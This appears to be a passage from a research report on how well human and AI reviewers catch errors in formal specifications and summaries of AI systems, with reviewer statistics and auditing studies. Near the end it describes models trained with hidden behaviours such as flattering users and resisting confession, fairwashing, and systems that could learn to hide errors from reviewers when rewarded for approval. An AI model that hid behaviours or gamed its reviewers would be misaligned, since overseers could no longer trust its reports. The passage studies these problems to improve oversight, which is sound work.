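The researchers tested this on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, and on the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it rejected none of the correct results they tried and exposed every faulty program. The ranges below cover three setups with two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash.

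| | HumanEval+, one language | HumanEval+, two languages | LiveCodeBench, one language | LiveCodeBench, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an accepted specification | 73% | 30% | 49% | 9% |
| Accepted specifications that were correct | 42–70% | 52–81% | 28–61% | 50–69% |
| Pairs of wrong specifications with the same meaning | 25% | 22% | 10% | 6% |

In the first two rows, voting accepted far more specifications than the new method. But only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had a correct specification among the drafts, so many of the specifications that voting accepted must have been wrong. The new method leaves most tasks unresolved, which is safer because an organisation can send those tasks to a person.

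But between 19% and 50% of the specifications that passed the two-language test were still wrong. One reason may be that using two languages made shared mistakes only modestly less common (last row), probably because both versions came from the same drafts. Larger models might do better, but on these figures, agreement between two formal versions can help set the order in which people review specifications and doesn't justify skipping the review.

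Disagreement between specifications can be more useful to a reviewer. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the task doesn't define the answer when the word to look for is empty. All ten specifications in one language gave "true" for that case, and eight of the ten in the other gave "false". No solver can determine which answer the user wants, so a person has to decide, but they only need to answer one short question.

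### Language models as reviewers

A language model could also read a specification and judge it as a person would. Feng and colleagues had one review each draft before testing. Seven faulty specifications out of 188 passed this review, and testing then caught two of them. Calculating the model's hit rate would also require the number of faulty drafts it sent back. The result shows that a mechanical test that takes little effort to run can find errors a language model has missed.

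Models can also be misled by the system they are supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, assembled 1,403 programs, of which 903 were wrong. They gave language models a written requirement and a program, and asked for a specification to check the program against the requirement. Some wrong programs passed the check, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. An overseer takes a similar risk by letting a model see how a trained system behaves before the model writes the rules for that system.

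Specialists disagree about whether language models should be used as judges. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a seminar held in September 2025. One working group strongly rejected using language models as judges and wanted them to generate and explain specifications instead. It also recommended using different models to cross-check one another, because a model that writes both the code and the specification may introduce the same bias into both. Another group listed language models as judges among the promising approaches for tasks that have no conventional way to determine the right answer.

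None of this shows whether models detect errors better than people do. To find out, researchers would have to give models and people the same mixture of right and wrong specifications and report hit rates and false alarm rates for each. Using experts' verdicts as the answer key isn't enough, because a model is then marked wrong whenever it is right and the experts are wrong. Zhao and colleagues' recheck of Lean statements suggests that experts are wrong often enough for this to matter.

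### Reducing what people have to read

Mathematics offers an example of how little people may need to read. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and published the result in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

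1. Experts had carefully checked the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

Only the first of these requires someone to understand the mathematics. Computers can do the rest quickly. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one checker went through the entire proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three, on machines running many processes in parallel.

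*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the whole claim is in two files and the other 175,185 contain only its proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines that a person has to read, including the list of axioms. The main line states that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

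Even this line had a questionable omission when the mathematician David Loeffler first announced it, because it did not exclude 1, where zeta has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's version of zeta happens to give about −0.977 at 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that a value of 0 would have made the statement "trivially false". Lean can now prove that the value isn't 0, so excluding 1 makes no difference. Two fellow experts noticed the omission because the line was short and many people cared about it.

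The line is short only because Mathlib defines its terms, and other statements need far more reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right.

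A proof can be evidence that a definition is correct, because some mistakes make a statement false, and nobody can prove a false statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, it is false, and no proof of it will pass. Similarly, the classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group is on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one could be missing from the list and the proof would fail. But a proof wouldn't reveal an unnecessary extra entry, because the statement would still be true. It also wouldn't reveal that a safety specification is too weak, because a weak specification is easier to prove than the right one.

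The formal statement can also differ from what people say about it. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. A manager who reads only the English description of a verified system could be misled in the same way.

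A statement of safe behaviour is harder to keep this short. The robot's safety condition, `G ¬(bay ∧ forklift)`, has fewer symbols than the Riemann hypothesis, but someone has to define `forklift` in terms of what the robot's cameras record. No shared library contains a definition that thousands of people have used and corrected. In the seminar report by Chechik and colleagues, the computer scientist Matthew Dwyer says it is very challenging to write precise requirements for systems that process raw images. One of the seminar's working groups listed even the question of what counts as a "bug" in an AI system among the key problems.

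A proof about the robot, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also depends on assumptions about physical things such as lamps, brakes and drivers. Reviewers have to read these assumptions along with the safety condition. Some safety conditions avoid most of these difficulties because they concern something easy to measure. For example, "the robot never enters the bay" requires no definition of a forklift and no assumption about the lamp. But the only route to the dock goes through the bay, so a robot that obeyed this rule could not make deliveries.

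## How much assurance does a reviewer's approval add?

An overseer needs to know how likely a summary is to be wrong once a reviewer has approved it, and the reviewer's hit rate alone doesn't show this. Suppose reviewers receive 100 summaries, 10 of them wrong. They reject 49% of the wrong ones and 26% of the right ones, the same rates at which the Python programmers rejected wrong and right assertions.

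| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Rejected | 4.9 | 23.4 | 28.3 | 17% |
| Approved | 5.1 | 66.6 | 71.7 | 7.1% |

The review lowers the share of wrong summaries only from 10% to 7.1%. The reviewers also reject 23 correct summaries, almost five for every wrong one they catch.

The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of wrong summaries for each right one:

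odds after approval = odds before × (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

For these reviewers, the multiplier is 0.51 ÷ 0.74, or 0.69, so an approval cuts the odds of an error by a little under a third. If half of the submitted summaries are wrong, 41% of the approved ones are wrong. If 1% of the submitted summaries are wrong, 0.7% of the approved ones are. An overseer therefore needs to know both the reviewers' rates and the share of submitted summaries that are wrong to tell how likely an approved summary is to be wrong.

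Other groups in the experiments would do better. The table again assumes that 10% of the summaries are wrong.

| Reviewers with the rates of … | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| the programmers who judged assertions | 49% | 26% | 7.1% |
| readers in the second robot experiment, if they were unbiased | 65% | 35% | 5.6% |
| the Budapest students who judged tests for the Bitcoin library | 77% | 20% | 3.1% |

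With a false alarm rate of 26%, a reviewer would need a hit rate of 93% to bring the share down to 1%.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The starting share of 10% is invented, and Kaufman and Murali measured judgements of single assertions about short functions, not of whole summaries. They expect people to have more trouble with more complex code, but trained reviewers with good tools might do much better. An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors in the material they review. A hundred planted errors would give the hit rate to within about 10 percentage points, if they are about as hard to spot as real ones.

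The value of an approval also depends on what happens after a rejection. If developers can send an unchanged summary to a new reviewer after each rejection, and reviewers judge independently, 88% of wrong summaries will be recorded as approved within three attempts.

### More errors and more reviewers

If a long summary contains five errors and a reviewer catches each with probability 0.49, independently of the others, the reviewer has a 97% chance of catching at least one but only a 2.8% chance of catching all five. The 97% matters if a single objection is enough to reject the summary permanently. More often, somebody would correct the errors the reviewer found, leaving two or three in place. If the summary also contains 20 correct statements, the reviewer will object to about five of them, so the author will receive seven or eight objections and have to work out which two or three are justified.

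An organisation could appoint two reviewers and let either of them reject a summary. If their judgements are independent, together they approve 26% of the wrong summaries and reject 45% of the right ones. About 5% of the summaries they approve are then wrong. Getting that share below 1% would take seven such reviewers, who would together reject 88% of the right summaries.

But reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for almost everyone to catch. In Kaufman and Murali's results for five functions, programmers caught the wrong assertion between 10% and 82% of the time, depending on the function, and 49% on average. The last column of the table below shows an estimate of how often every reviewer would miss the error, calculated from each function's own rate and then averaged across the five.

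| Number of reviewers | All miss the error, if every error is equally hard | All miss the error, with the five functions' own rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

Ten reviewers would almost never all miss an error of average difficulty, but all ten would miss the error in `common` about a third of the time. These five functions exaggerate the effect because they include the most extreme cases. But the errors in any real set almost certainly vary in difficulty too, and this variation always makes extra reviewers less useful than the simple calculation suggests.

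Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently developed programs also fail independently. Programs by different people sometimes contained the same mistake, according to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026). Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, and that the other grounds for assuming independence are too weak.

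Specialists in human reliability, who estimate how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear plants, adjust for this. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a standard method with five levels of dependence between two people's errors, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, a person who would otherwise fail with probability N fails with probability (1 + N) ÷ 2 once the first person has failed. With N at 0.51, the second reviewer would miss 76% of the errors that the first one missed. If the same formula also describes how often they agree on correct summaries, two approvals lower the share of wrong summaries to 6.2%, instead of the 5% expected if the reviewers judged independently.

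Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, argues that such dependence comes from shared working conditions rather than from the first error itself. For reviewers, these conditions could include a misleading notation or a tight deadline. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that members of a review team first work separately to avoid groupthink. But reviewers working separately can still misread "once R becomes satisfied" in the same way. It probably helps more to combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as having a forklift driver judge example runs and using a program to look for gaps in the rules.

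### Do weak readers defeat these schemes?

One could conclude from such numbers that the schemes cannot work, since a proof helps little if people have approved the wrong specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal guarantees move the problem into the specification and the world model without solving it. He would rather people spent their time working out directly what could go wrong.

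Reviewers might do better than these experiments suggest if they had better tools or more training. Siu and colleagues, who reported some of the worst results, proposed showing people several specifications to choose from, adding example runs, and rewriting specifications in equivalent forms that are easier to use. Later evidence supports adding examples, since people in Prasad and colleagues' experiments did much better when they judged cases than when they read formulas. The case for training is weaker, because familiarity with formal methods helped only a little in the robot game and programming experience made no detectable difference in the assertion study. But nobody seems to have tested people after months of practice at finding faults in specifications.

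Another reply is that symbolic summaries are valuable mainly because machines can check them. *Intent Formalization* describes a case in which expert reviewers had labelled a specification for finding the elements that two lists share as "strong", but an automated check showed that an empty list always satisfied it. Across the evaluation, such checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

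Suppose that a program finds six of the ten wrong summaries before anyone reads them and raises no false alarms. The share of wrong summaries then falls to 4.3% without a reviewer, and to 3.0% with one if the programmers' rates hold for the remaining summaries. Most of the improvement comes from the program. But the program may remove the easier errors, in which case reviewers would catch less than 49% of the rest.

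Defenders also want to make the specifications easier to get right. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann explains that a specification can cautiously mark the situations a system must stay out of, without describing everything people value. In one design she discusses, a simple controller backs up a more capable AI controller, and the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over and bring the system to safety. For the warehouse robot, the backup might be a short program that stops it, but people would still have to notice that a stop in the middle of the loading bay isn't safe.

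Hatfield-Dodds also criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that machines for making DNA should prove that each sequence is harmless to humans, because biologists are nowhere near able to define "harmless". Omohundro answers in the comments on Ammann's post that they had a much simpler rule in mind. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove that a sequence is on the list. Almost anyone could read that rule correctly. The difficult judgement of which sequences are safe would be made by the board, whose members are biologists and don't need to read logic. This seems a good division of labour where a list is possible, but nobody can list every safe thing a robot might do among people.

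The proposals differ on who should approve a specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark has "you, the human" write it. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the acceptable level of risk set by collective deliberation. Ammann sees an advantage in letting different people audit an explicit specification, because many of those it affects can then give feedback. She adds that this alone doesn't close the gap between a specification and what people intend. A wider public could object to a risk threshold without reading a formula, but would be less help in finding a missing "always", because most readers habitually fill in the word.

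Critics also reply that real specifications are longer than the ones in the experiments, and that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to which approvals to trust. In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is needed. Ammann herself says the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify.

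Rewarding a system for getting its summaries approved would create a more serious problem. *Intent Formalization* calls AI-generated code "plausible by construction" because it looks right and often passes a few tests without being correct. Rewards for approval could strengthen this tendency, because errors that reviewers catch would disappear from the system's output while errors they overlook would remain. Suppose all ten wrong summaries came to contain errors as hard to see as the one in `common`, which 10% of programmers caught. Reviewers who still rejected 26% of right summaries would approve nine wrong ones and about 67 right ones. An approved summary would then be slightly more likely to be wrong than an unread one (12% versus 10%).

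No experiment seems to have trained a system to write formal summaries that reviewers approve, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the fairwashing experiment showed that a program can search for rule lists that make an unfair model look fairer. An overseer can reduce the danger by keeping reviewers' verdicts out of training and by testing summaries mechanically against the model. The mechanical test protects against false descriptions of the model but not against a specification that is too loose, because a system can actually satisfy a loose specification.

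How much this matters depends on what the approval is for. One commenter on Ammann's post, who works on Guaranteed Safe AI, describes that approach as adding slices of Swiss cheese, imperfect layers of protection with holes in different places, and concludes that "guaranteed" is therefore the wrong word. A review that cuts the odds of an error by a third may be worth doing as one layer among several, but the programmers' error rates would be too high if the safety of the whole system depended on that review.

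### Auditing with and without a summary

Defenders can also reply that a person who reads a formula badly may still learn more from it than from a neural network's weights. This is very likely true, but an auditor without a summary wouldn't realistically read the weights. They would watch the system work, test it or use other tools. An experiment would settle the matter if it gave two groups of reviewers the same models, time and access, gave only one group symbolic summaries, and compared how many faulty and sound models each group rejected. Nobody appears to have done this.

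A study of moderate size could detect a rise in the hit rate from 49% to 64%. By a rough calculation, it would need about 170 independent judgements of faulty models in each group, and a similar number for sound models.

The apartment-price experiments came close to testing what a reviewer's approval adds, because they showed the model's formula to only some participants. Those who saw it were usually worse at correcting an absurd price, but they were asked to estimate prices, not to approve or reject the model.

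In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) ran a study closer to this report's subject. They planted a fault in a simulated driver that made it try to hit other cars whenever it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. Thirteen graduate students tried to work out what triggered this behavior. Eight could search for videos with the menu-based temporal-logic queries described earlier, and five had a fixed set of 40 videos that a program had selected as important. Four of the eight eventually named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five.

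Four of the five people in the fixed-video group had the right trigger among their early guesses, compared with two of the eight who had queries. But three of those four later dropped it for a vaguer answer. They complained that they couldn't call up the videos they needed to test an idea. The queries seem to have helped people check their guesses more than form them, although 13 people are too few for statistics. The students also knew there was a fault, so the study gives no false alarm rate. And they wrote formal queries instead of reviewing a formal summary.

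Newer studies of readable policies have no comparison group without a summary, so they don't show whether a summary helps people find more faults. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people were shown a decision tree and situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and predicted what the tree would do. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of policy summary with another kind and found that the new one helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinate.

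Research on language models does include such comparisons, but the auditors are usually AI systems and the tools don't produce symbolic summaries. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied prompts and returned the model's continuations.

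Tools for inspecting a model's internals had mixed effects. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes ignored a useful tool, followed a false lead, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Human reviewers could fail in the same ways even with a perfectly accurate summary.

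Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, show why the group without the tool matters. They asked AI systems to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than the transcript alone. The tools changed predictions and sometimes supplied a useful clue, but their output was misleading or irrelevant often enough to cancel the gain. Without the transcript-only group, the researchers could have seen the helpful cases and concluded that the tools worked.
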